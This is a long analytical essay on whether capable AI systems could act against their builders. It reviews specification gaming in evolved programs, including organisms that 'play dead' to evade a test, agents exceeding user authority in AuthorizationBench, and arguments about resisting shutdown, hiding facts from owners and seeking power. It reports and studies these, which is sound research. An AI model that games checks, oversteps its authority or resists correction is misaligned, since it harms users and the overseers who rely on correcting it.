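The comparison with a gust of wind comes from the standard. Drivers already cope with gusts, so engineers can accept a nudge of the same size. The robotaxis belong to Waymo, an Alphabet company. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query…*, but driving past a stopped school bus is hazardous whether or not a child is crossing.

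The bottom right cell is the main concern. Once engineers know of a hazard, they can redesign the car, restrict where it drives, or judge the risk small enough to accept. They can do none of this for a hazard they haven't found. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says the standard's originality lies in treating this cell explicitly.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes two ways that testing is meant to reduce unknown hazards. Engineers vary the conditions of a drive, systematically or at random, to search for unknown situations, and can then work on the hazards they find. They also use statistics to show that the hazards they have not found are rare enough.

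Suppose a test fleet drives n kilometres without hazardous behaviour. If such behaviour occurred at an average rate of r per kilometre, the chance of a clean run that long would be e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show that it is below one in 10 million kilometres, they would need 30 million clean kilometres. That is a lot of driving, but the resulting limit covers even hazards that nobody thought to put on a list of known failures.

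The calculation assumes that the test resembles real use. Engineers would learn little about snow from thirty million kilometres in sunshine, and a change to the software may make the old result useless. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, reviewed 159 articles on how to produce test scenarios and concluded that none of the established techniques met the standard's requirements. They also point out that the standard has no measure of how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world, so a manufacturer cannot use it to determine when a car is ready for release. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that engineers usually promise safety only under defined conditions. A car without a driver must itself avoid leaving those conditions. Builders of general-purpose AI agents face a harder problem because they define few such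 conditions.

Reichenbächer and colleagues also stress that the size of a cell represents the number of situations in it, not the risk they pose. One unknown hazard on a busy road may add a great deal of risk, while a million harmless surprises add none. The number of times a system has surprised its builder is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

### Predicting the result without the steps

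People can predict the outcome of a system's behaviour without being able to predict any of its next steps. *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of a friend who drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can confidently predict that you will arrive even though you can't predict a single turn. To make that prediction, you need to know that your friend wants to get you there, drives well enough and knows the city.

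Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Programmers who want a program to play better than any human therefore can't expect to predict its exact moves unaided. Yet the stronger the program becomes, the more certain they can be that it will win. Arbital calls this combination *Vingean uncertainty*. Seen this way, Arthur Samuel's inability to predict his checkers program came with building a program that could beat him, and didn't show that anything had gone wrong.

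This is reassuring only if the builder knows the system's goal. Samuel knew it because he had fixed the sign of the most important term himself. The researchers who trained an agent to collect coins in CoinRun thought they knew its goal, but it ran skilfully past the coin to the end of the level. More skill would only have taken it to the wrong place more reliably. If the builder is mistaken about the goal, the reasoning that lets us predict a chess program's victory lets us predict that a capable system will succeed at something nobody wanted.

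The steps also have to be harmless. You can predict that your friend will reach the airport but not whether he will run a red light on the way. This doesn't matter in chess, because no legal move can hurt anyone. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it "won't suddenly reach out and upset the board".

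Even in a board game, a program's unforeseen behaviour can have effects beyond the board. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs by having a computer repeatedly copy them with random changes and keep the ones that score best. In one story, students in a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One evolved player won many games by immediately making a move very far away. The other programs expanded their representation of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

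This player could only name a square, and it produced the result its author wanted. But other programs received the square as data, and there it had an effect unrelated to tic-tac-toe. To know that side effects are confined, a builder has to examine everything that receives the system's output, not just the rules of the game.

### A move, a braking system and a proof

AlphaGo, a Go program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game became famous. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of such a move at 1 in 10,000. Fan Hui, a professional player who had lost 5–0 to the program the previous October, explained on Google Arts & Culture that this figure was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a human player was to choose the move. It therefore measures how unusual the move would be for a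 human. Lee played an equally improbable move in the fourth game and won, so an improbable move is not in itself a sign that a player is out of control.

DeepMind didn't need to have anyone examine move 37 before AlphaGo played it, since the worst it could do was lose a game. Some of the evolved programs that Lehman and colleagues describe could have been dangerous outside a simulation. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but almost at once he had programs with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. They applied an enormous force. The number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded no strain on the aircraft or the pilot, though in a real landing that force would probably have killed the pilot.

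Move 37 was a good move that people had overlooked, while Feldt's programs found a mistake in the scoring. A search process keeps whatever scores best, and exploiting a flaw in the scoring is often the easiest way to score well. Its surprises are therefore more likely to be bad than behaviour chosen at random would be. Karl Sims met the same problem when he evolved simulated swimmers. They moved at unrealistic speeds by twitching small body parts, which made small errors in the simulated physics add up to free energy. After he corrected the errors, the creatures evolved movements that obeyed the laws of physics.

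The best reason to treat a surprise as a warning is that it shows the builder has misunderstood something about the system or the test. Feldt was right to be suspicious of results that were too good. But we cannot tell from the collection how often surprises are of this kind, because its organisers chose the anecdotes from 90 submissions as a set of "greatest hits".

The third output is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that such checking goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of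 logic. Checking a proof this way takes too many steps to do by hand.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

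The checkers had to find out only whether each step followed by the rules, not whether the Riemann hypothesis was true. That work is mechanical, so Turing's theorem about the halting problem is no obstacle. Mathematicians can therefore trust a proof that they could not have predicted and do not yet fully understand. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. His 265-page draft explaining the proof for human readers was much less complete, since it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

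A computer check applies only to the exact statement in the code, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns. The post, on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It also reports that OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026, and that in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a Lean file existed could have been misled.

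So builders still have to specify what they want, but the specification may be short enough for experts to read, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis. But the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, another theorem that an AI system recently proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult ones.

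The checkers can also have bugs. Joachim Breitner wrote one of the two checkers that come with a proof of their own reliability. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent would exploit one instead of doing the proof. He had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Still, Feldt's programs had exploited their simulator in much the same way, so guarding against it was sensible.

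A correct output can still be harmful. A method for breaking a bank's encryption might pass every test of correctness, and being correct would make it more dangerous. A check protects people only if it tests for the harm they are worried about.

### What makes an output dangerous

The danger of these outputs depends less on whether anyone expected them than on what can happen to them next. The first consideration is what the system can affect, because an output that affects nothing can do no harm. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, researchers scored evolved programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, which left the scoring software with nothing to compare, and it gave every program a perfect score. The task didn't require the ability to delete files, and the program couldn't have done this without it.

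It also matters whether anyone can undo the effect. If the researchers had copies of the deleted files, they could restore them in a few minutes, but no one can undo a collision with a child. The faster an effect spreads, the more harm it can do before anyone reacts. The false marks went to a whole population of programs at once, and a mistake in shared software can similarly cause thousands of cars to make the same error on the same day. A human driver who misunderstands a traffic rule endangers only the people near one car. But shared software also lets the builder correct every car at once, if the correction works.

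Whether someone checks the output before using it depends partly on what kind of output it is. A proof does nothing until people decide to rely on it, so there is time to check. When an AI agent deletes a file or sends a payment, the output takes effect immediately. The builder can require approval first, but this makes the agent slower and less useful. Even the Riemann proof could have had effects before anyone relied on it, because compiling it meant running code that an AI model had written. Xena describes compiling such code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, since in theory it could delete all the user's files. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code.

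Finally, the system may work against correction, as the bottle factory's controller would if it falsified the stock figures. This is especially serious because it also weakens the other protections. Whether a capable system would have any reason to do this is a separate question.

A strong safeguard can make up for a weak or missing one. Nobody checked AlphaGo's move 37 beforehand, and AlphaGo could not take it back, but the move affected nothing outside the game. The Riemann proof has spread around the world and can't be recalled, but people could check it before relying on it.

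Unforeseen behaviour matters mainly when safety depends on anticipating what the machine will do, as it does with a list of forbidden actions. It matters much less if the builder has disconnected the machine from everything it could damage. Premise 2 is true of almost any system that can affect enough of the world, since some possible action would do harm. But the premise doesn't establish how likely the system is to take such an action.

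Waymo's robotaxis show that behaviour can be foreseen and still be dangerous. The US road safety regulator began investigating in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed one of the cars going around a stopped school bus with its stop arm out and lights flashing. Waymo said it had finished correcting the software in all affected vehicles by 17 November. A year later the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents in the regulator's earlier evaluation happened after 17 November. The new inquiry has not reached a finding, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. But both the company and the regulator knew about the problem before the later incidents. That knowledge allowed Waymo to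 attempt a fix, but it made children safer only to the extent that the fix worked.

By contrast, an experiment by Charles Ofria, also in the collection by Lehman and colleagues, produced behaviour that was unauthorised but harmless. Ofria was studying small self-copying programs called digital organisms, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever one mutated, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. Rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, in effect "playing dead". When Ofria varied the inputs, the organisms evolved to perform, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up copying, so some of them still passed the test. He finally succeeded by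 tracking copying rates down each family line and removing any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

The organisms exceeded a limit that Ofria had set and evaded the test that enforced it, though they had no will of their own. Ofria only lost some time and was confused for a while, because the organisms could do nothing but copy themselves inside his computer. The same behaviour would be far more serious in a car. If the car's software had come to behave differently under test conditions, 30 million test kilometres without an incident would be no evidence of how it drives on an ordinary road. Since Ofria's experiment, researchers have measured how often AI agents exceed their authority, both with and without causing harm.

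## Would a capable system have reason to resist its builders?

Charles Ofria's digital organisms hid their copying speed from his test without planning to. Mutation produced the behavior and selection preserved it. A system that can plan might evade its builders because doing so helps with its task. The bottle factory's controller, for example, might falsify the stock figures to keep production going. If capable systems generally have this reason to resist, Wiener's argument becomes much stronger, because a system that worked against its builders' attempts to predict and interrupt it would make premise 3 true of many more builders.

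A machine can have reason to resist its builders without fearing death, if it pursues a goal, foresees the effects of its actions and chooses accordingly.

### Staying on, keeping the goal, gaining resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the modern case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), where he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". He illustrated these tendencies with a robot that only plays chess in a conference talk the next year, later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

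Suppose the robot's goal is to win as many chess games as it can. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that. If someone changes its goal to winning at checkers, it will win fewer chess games, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. More energy and more computers would help it win, and its goal gives it no reason to care who owns them. Omohundro concluded that unless its designers were very careful, the robot would fight attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

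He also thought that barriers would not hold such a system for long, because an intelligent machine would treat each one as another problem to solve. This part of the argument assumes that the machine is able to defeat whatever its builders put in its way, and having a goal doesn't give a machine that ability, though it may give it a reason to try.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the argument more general in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he defended two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not have a goal that people would find sensible. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will still pursue similar instrumental goals, which are means to an end, like the keys that one agent in the video-game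 experiments collected to open chests. Bostrom's list of these shared goals includes survival, keeping the final goal stable, resources, better thinking and better technology.

Bostrom disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Few people feel an urge to file a tax return, but most do it because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of nearly everything else they want. A machine could likewise avoid shutdown without feeling any urge to survive, because being shut down would get in the way of its goals.

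Even a modest goal may not limit a machine's use of resources. Bostrom imagines a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine would keep checking if it had no better use for the resources and no penalty for using them. Even a very small penalty for using electricity would eventually end the checking.

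Critics have questioned whether a machine will do something just because it would help the machine reach its goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. He concludes in *Instrumental Divergence* that to predict whether a machine will seek power, we have to know what it would give up by doing so and how likely it is to fail. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments about what would help a machine reach its goals need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

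The usual reply is that a superintelligent machine could gain power with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so nobody can say what the drawbacks are for a machine without knowing its goals. This is right about enormous projects such as taking over a country, but less convincing about small acts of resistance. Falsifying a stock figure takes the controller a fraction of a second, and doing so would be a serious drawback only if its goals included honesty or respecting its owner's wishes.

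### When builders do not choose the goal

Builders could avoid most of this if they could reliably make a system care about such things. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can do that with anything like today's methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody writes a modern AI system's goals into it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system does well on the training tasks, and many different goals could lead to the same good performance. Their main comparison is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who like sweet food, and who went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to end up, similarly, with preferences that its builders never intended.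 In their view, people would be of little use for satisfying those preferences, might switch the system off or build a rival to it, and take up matter and energy that it could use for something else. They conclude that the system would get rid of people, including its builders.

In a 2023 statement that Gallow quotes, Yudkowsky said the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances is that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

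The CoinRun experiment supports the first part of this argument. But the goal the system learned, running to where the coin had always been, was close to the intended one and far from random. The comparison with evolution also leaves out advantages that builders have. They can test a system in unfamiliar situations, notice an unintended goal and change the training, whereas evolution had no such way to correct the taste for sweet things. Still, builders may not think of the right test, and a system that could detect the test might behave well only until it ended.

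Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that if a system is powerful, slightly wrong goals are enough to kill everyone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about incomplete objectives gives this some support, but it only covers machines that push an objective to the limit without interruption. Whether training produces systems that single-minded is a separate question from whether it produces the right goals. The comparison with evolution doesn't help much with the question of single-mindedness, since people evolved to like sugar but few would do great harm to get more of it.

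### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the best-known result, and a small case conveys the idea.

Suppose the bottle factory's controller can either let its owner shut it down or keep running. Shutdown leads to one permanent outcome, S. If the controller keeps running, it can bring about any one of three other permanent outcomes, A, B or C. We don't know which of the four it values most, and we treat each as equally likely. Shutdown is best only if the controller values S most, which happens one time in four. The other three times, it does better to keep running. If running gave it 99 outcomes to choose from instead of three, running would be best 99 times in 100.

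Turner and colleagues reach a similar result without assuming that we are ignorant of the goal. Four values, say 10, 7, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. S gets the 10 in 6 of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. Whatever the four values are, most assignments favour continuing to run. The general theorem applies when the long-run outcomes of one choice include a copy of those of the other. At least as many assignments then favour the choice with more outcomes as favour the choice with fewer.

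"Power" here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. It is measured, roughly, as the best result a system could get from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. If the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, a controller that has shut down gets the value of S, which averages 0.5, while one that can still choose the best of A, B and C gets 0.75 on average.

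The result about shutdown depends on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the system can see which one it is in.
- The system always makes the best possible choice for its reward.
- It cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, so what happens on the way to an outcome doesn't matter.
- Shutdown is one state that the system can never leave, and staying on leads to more than one lasting outcome.
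- Every shuffling of the reward counts equally.

The theorem isn't specific to shutdown. It also implies that a robot moving around a room will tend not to stay forever at any particular spot, such as the middle of the carpet. The robot may still pass through the middle, because it can leave again. Shutdown differs only in that the system can't leave, so a system whose goal is to end up anywhere else has to avoid shutdown altogether.

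A choice that leads to more power also isn't always better. In one of the paper's examples, the move toward more power is best for only a third of possible rewards and is a detour for the rest.

Turner and colleagues wrote that systems cannot see everything in most real tasks, and that trained systems rarely make the best possible choices. They also wrote that they had not proved that superintelligent systems would seek power, and they had no formal account of when a system that seeks power takes it from others. In the small case, the owner loses nothing when the controller keeps running unless he wanted it to stop.

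*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a later paper by Turner and Tadepalli, removed some of the assumptions. They considered systems that choose imperfectly, or even partly at random, and that see only part of their surroundings. They found that what matters is whether changing some setting, such as the reward, can redirect the system towards many different outcomes. If it can, most settings will direct it to where more outcomes are available.

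Turner has become more cautious about what all this shows. The original paper assumes that a reward function describes the trained agent's goals. According to a footnote in the version reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, this is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but sometimes not true at all. Turner has since called it a mistake to treat reward as what a trained system seeks, and has come to agree with a critic that thinking about perfect choices was misguided. He still thinks the theorems are informative about systems that plan towards internal goals, however they acquired them, but the theorems can't be used to predict which goals a system will have.

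### What can we learn by counting goals?

Critics of the theorem have asked why a count of possible goals should be evidence about actual ones. Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, though he thinks it reasonable to doubt this because an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. He then uses decision theory to work out what an agent with random desires would tend to choose, and finds much weaker tendencies than Bostrom expected.

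His agent can care about everything that happens, including how it reaches a result. An agent that most wants to calculate the digits of pi might not want to take time off to seize more computers. An agent that wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the milk if it stopped to gather resources. If the agent makes a single choice between two options, with no choices after it, random desires are equally likely to favour either option, even if one of them is survival.

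With three or more options, there is a small bias towards plans that leave less to chance. An agent may strongly like or dislike a plan with a certain result, whereas a plan that could end in many ways has an average value near the middle, so the certain plan comes top more often. In Gallow's illustration with three options, the chances of coming top are about 38%, 33% and 29%, rather than 33% each. He adds that this bias might not favour survival, because the future may be less predictable with a new and disruptive machine in it.

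Gallow does find a bias towards choices that leave more options for later, as in the example with A, B and C, and a bias towards keeping one's present desires. He thinks these biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly.

Even the bias towards keeping one's goals is in dispute. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require it. On their account, an agent acts irrationally if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. But an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so there is never a time when it has the goal and fails to take the means to it. This seems right about a goal that lapses. It seems less persuasive if the owner tells the controller on Friday that he will change its goal on Monday. Over the weekend, the controller still has the old goal and can see that the change will make that goal harder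 to achieve.

A better answer to Gallow is that the goals of real systems are not random, and the way they differ from random goals may make the problem worse. Most random desires over whole histories of the world are bizarre and give an agent no steady reason to do anything. Builders prefer simple measures that add up over time, such as bottles per hour or games won. With such a goal, each extra hour of operation brings more reward, so the system nearly always has a reason to stay on. But builders also set goals that can be completed, such as fetching the milk. Knowing that goals aren't random therefore doesn't settle whether a system has reason to resist its builders, because that depends on which goals it has.

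In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object more broadly to the argument that training will probably produce a system that schemes against its builders, because more of the goals compatible with good behaviour in training lead to scheming than do not. They point out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never work. Suppose a network has learned to label its training pictures correctly as cats or dogs, and we show it ten new ones. It could label them in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all compatible with perfect performance in training, but only one is entirely right. Counting each way as equally likely would give the network less than one chance in a thousand of getting all ten right. In practice, trained networks often do, because training strongly favours some solutions over others.

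This is a good reason to reject any argument that treats every possible goal as equally likely. Such an argument would have to weight each goal by how often training produces it, and nobody knows those weights for large models. But the success of trained networks on new pictures doesn't show that they also learn the intended goals, and the CoinRun agent didn't learn its intended goal. Rejecting the argument therefore removes one reason to expect bad goals without giving builders a new reason to expect good ones.

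Omohundro's reasoning also holds up against this objection because it doesn't depend on counting. His robot had exactly the goal its builder gave it. Even training that works perfectly could produce a controller with a reason to stay on, if its builder trained it to care only about output.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking over

Even if a capable system has some reason to avoid shutdown, much more has to be true before it takes over the world. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that writers on the subject tend to conflate: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He has no doubt that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and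 the rule of law. He argues that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that an AI system would have no such scruples, or only very weak ones.

His most effective criticism of the theorem by Turner and colleagues uses a case he calls Dreamland. Instead of one shutdown state, the builder offers the system a large network of states where it does something harmless, like counting sheep. Once the system enters this network, it can never leave. If 30 such states replace S in the example with A, B and C, then by the same counting, going to Dreamland is best 30 times in 33.

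Thorstad sees two possible responses for the theorem's supporters, both awkward. They could accept the result, which gives builders an easy way to make systems retire peacefully. Or they could object that any sensible machine would value all these states alike because they are much the same. In that case, the number of states was never a good guide to the machine's behaviour, even when shutdown was a single state. The second response is surely right. A builder can describe a switched-off machine as being in one state, or in thousands that differ only in the time on the clock, and the description shouldn't change what the machine does.

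Thorstad also examines an earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares, of how an agent gathers resources. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent gives each region a weight. An agent that is indifferent to a region will strip it whenever the resources there are worth more elsewhere than those used to collect them. An agent that cares about the region will also strip it if the gain elsewhere is large enough. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning because he cares little about them. In the same model, the agent would bring resources into the region where people live if its builders gave that region a high weight. Thorstad thinks they could easily do so, which is true in the model because somebody types in the weight as a number, but Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows how to do this for a trained system.

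Thorstad also complains that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp why they shouldn't. Existing systems can already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgments. But a system could know what people think is wrong without caring about it, and a controller that knows its owner would object has a better idea of what to hide. Thorstad recognises the difference between understanding and motivation, but he wants those who predict disaster to argue that the motivation will be missing, rather than assume it.

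He is right that the theorems do not show that capable systems will probably disempower humanity, but Wiener's argument requires much less. If the controller delays its shutdown by ten seconds while an engineer has an arm in the machinery, premise 3 is true of that action, even if the controller has no further goals. A weak tendency to resist correction would not support the claim that everyone will die, but it would be enough to make some systems dangerous to the people who run them, provided those systems could do serious harm.

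### A machine that is unsure what people want

The machine described so far knows its goal and treats its owner as an obstacle. Alan Turing mentioned the obvious remedy, "turning off the power at strategic moments", in a 1951 radio lecture. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine would have a reason to let people turn it off. They found that it would if its goal were to do what is best for a person and it were unsure what that is.

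Suppose the controller is deciding whether to start a night shift, which is worth 10 to the owner if it is good for him and −10 if it is bad. The controller can disable its off switch and start the shift, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and let the owner decide.

Suppose the controller estimates a 60% chance that the shift is good. If it starts the shift without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner decide, and he always allows a good shift and stops a bad one, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Leaving the switch alone therefore raises the expected value by 4. The table gives the same calculation for a more confident controller, and for an owner who makes the wrong decision one time in five.

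| Controller's confidence that the shift is good | Starts without asking | Owner decides and never errs | Owner decides and errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

With a perfect owner, the controller never has a reason to disable the switch, but its gain from leaving the switch alone falls to zero as it becomes certain. With the fallible owner, a controller that is 90% confident already does better by not asking. In this example, the controller benefits from leaving the switch alone as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than the controller is.

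Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made a more generous assumption about people, that they rarely make mistakes when a lot is at stake, but the same two factors still conflict. Sometimes the machine should ignore the person. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

The gain exists because the owner's decision gives the controller information. If he pressed the button at random, it would provide no information, and the controller would have no reason to keep the button working. So the result depends on how the machine interprets a human command to stop, and builders cannot get the benefit just by fitting a switch.

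Builders can't simply make the machine as unsure as possible about what its owner wants, because a machine with no idea will make useless proposals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating the machine's uncertainty makes it easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. This is a problem for builders of general-purpose agents, which can take a great many actions.

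The model also assumes that the owner's decision is the controller's only new information about what he wants. If there were another source, the controller might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A controller that studies its owner for years will also become more confident about what he wants. That does no harm if it has understood him, but if it has systematically misread him, it will be most confident, and least willing to stop, in the cases where he most needs to stop it.

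The game's most serious limitation is that the machine already has the right goal, in a general sense, which is to do whatever is good for the person. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that nobody can build a machine with that goal. An agent like the one in CoinRun does not consider what its researchers would prefer. Still, the game is a counterexample to the claim that every intelligent machine with a goal must have a reason to resist. Whether a machine has such a reason depends on what its goal is, how sure it is of that goal, and how far it can rely on the people who can switch it off.

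We need experiments to find out how strongly existing systems tend to protect themselves. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", the same rating they gave the evidence for goal misgeneralisation. They also wrote that their review does not count against the theoretical arguments, since the tendency might appear only in systems more capable than those they covered. That is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test. Those who expect more capable systems to resist should say roughly how capable a system has to be before its good behaviour would count as evidence against their view.

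## What do controlled tests show about agents exceeding their instructions?

Researchers can measure how often agents exceed their instructions by giving them tasks in which a forbidden action is possible and counting how often they take it. Most of these tests cover unauthorised behaviour, such as the bottle factory's controller starting line 3, and a few cover resistance to being stopped. The tools and accounts are usually simulated, so the agents' mistakes do no real damage.

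### A test of authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 real cases of agents going beyond what their users authorised, drawing on news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers. They turned each case into a sandboxed task for an agent, then made 242 variations by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure, for a total of 286 tasks.

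Each task has an authorisation contract that sets out the user's instruction, the results that count as finishing the job, and the actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to find out why a program won't compile and allows it to consult an online forum, but not to post there through the user's account. In one run, the agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix. The test records separately that the agent finished the job and that it exceeded its authority.

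The sandbox lets the agent take the forbidden action, because being able to do something is not the same as having permission. It also always provides a permitted way to finish the task. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses improper proposals, but never volunteers where the limit is.

Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. They ran each model at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, which are programs that run a model in a loop and connect it to tools. The agent took an action outside the user's authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one of GLM 5.3. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs in one harness and 18.9% in another, so the rates depend on the harness as well as the model.

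Zhang and colleagues' tests don't support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one. They started from cases in which an agent had overstepped, and built each task around some pressure to do so again. Most everyday tasks contain no such pressure, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. On the other hand, the AI model that judged the runs checked only for the actions listed in each contract, so it would have missed any other overstepping.

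Zhang and colleagues made 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorised action did direct harm, such as losing money or exposing private data. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So the prospect of harm did little to deter the agents, and we can't assume that they overstep only in trivial matters.

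In the same result, more than a third of the runs in which an agent overstepped were on tasks where doing so caused no direct harm, so not every unauthorised action should be counted as harmful. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks which emails she could delete and finds that the agent has already deleted a few promotional ones. They argue that this still damages the user's trust and sense of control. That is reasonable, but such damage is far less serious than the harm premise 4 requires.

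More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Builders therefore can't rely on more reasoning to keep an agent within its authority.

Agents also overstep without an attacker. In another 87 pairs, they did so in 23.5% of runs when the pressure was innocent, typically a permitted procedure that took more steps than an available shortcut. They overstepped in 17.6% of runs when somebody had planted malicious text, such as a command to take the forbidden action. The rate may be lower with planted text because builders have trained their models to distrust such commands.

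Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task, but it doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping. An agent may ask because it is already cautious, or because the limit is easy to notice in that task. In 68% of the 313 runs in which the agent both overstepped and asked a question, it asked only after it had first overstepped. The simulated user also never wrongly gave permission, whereas a tired person might.

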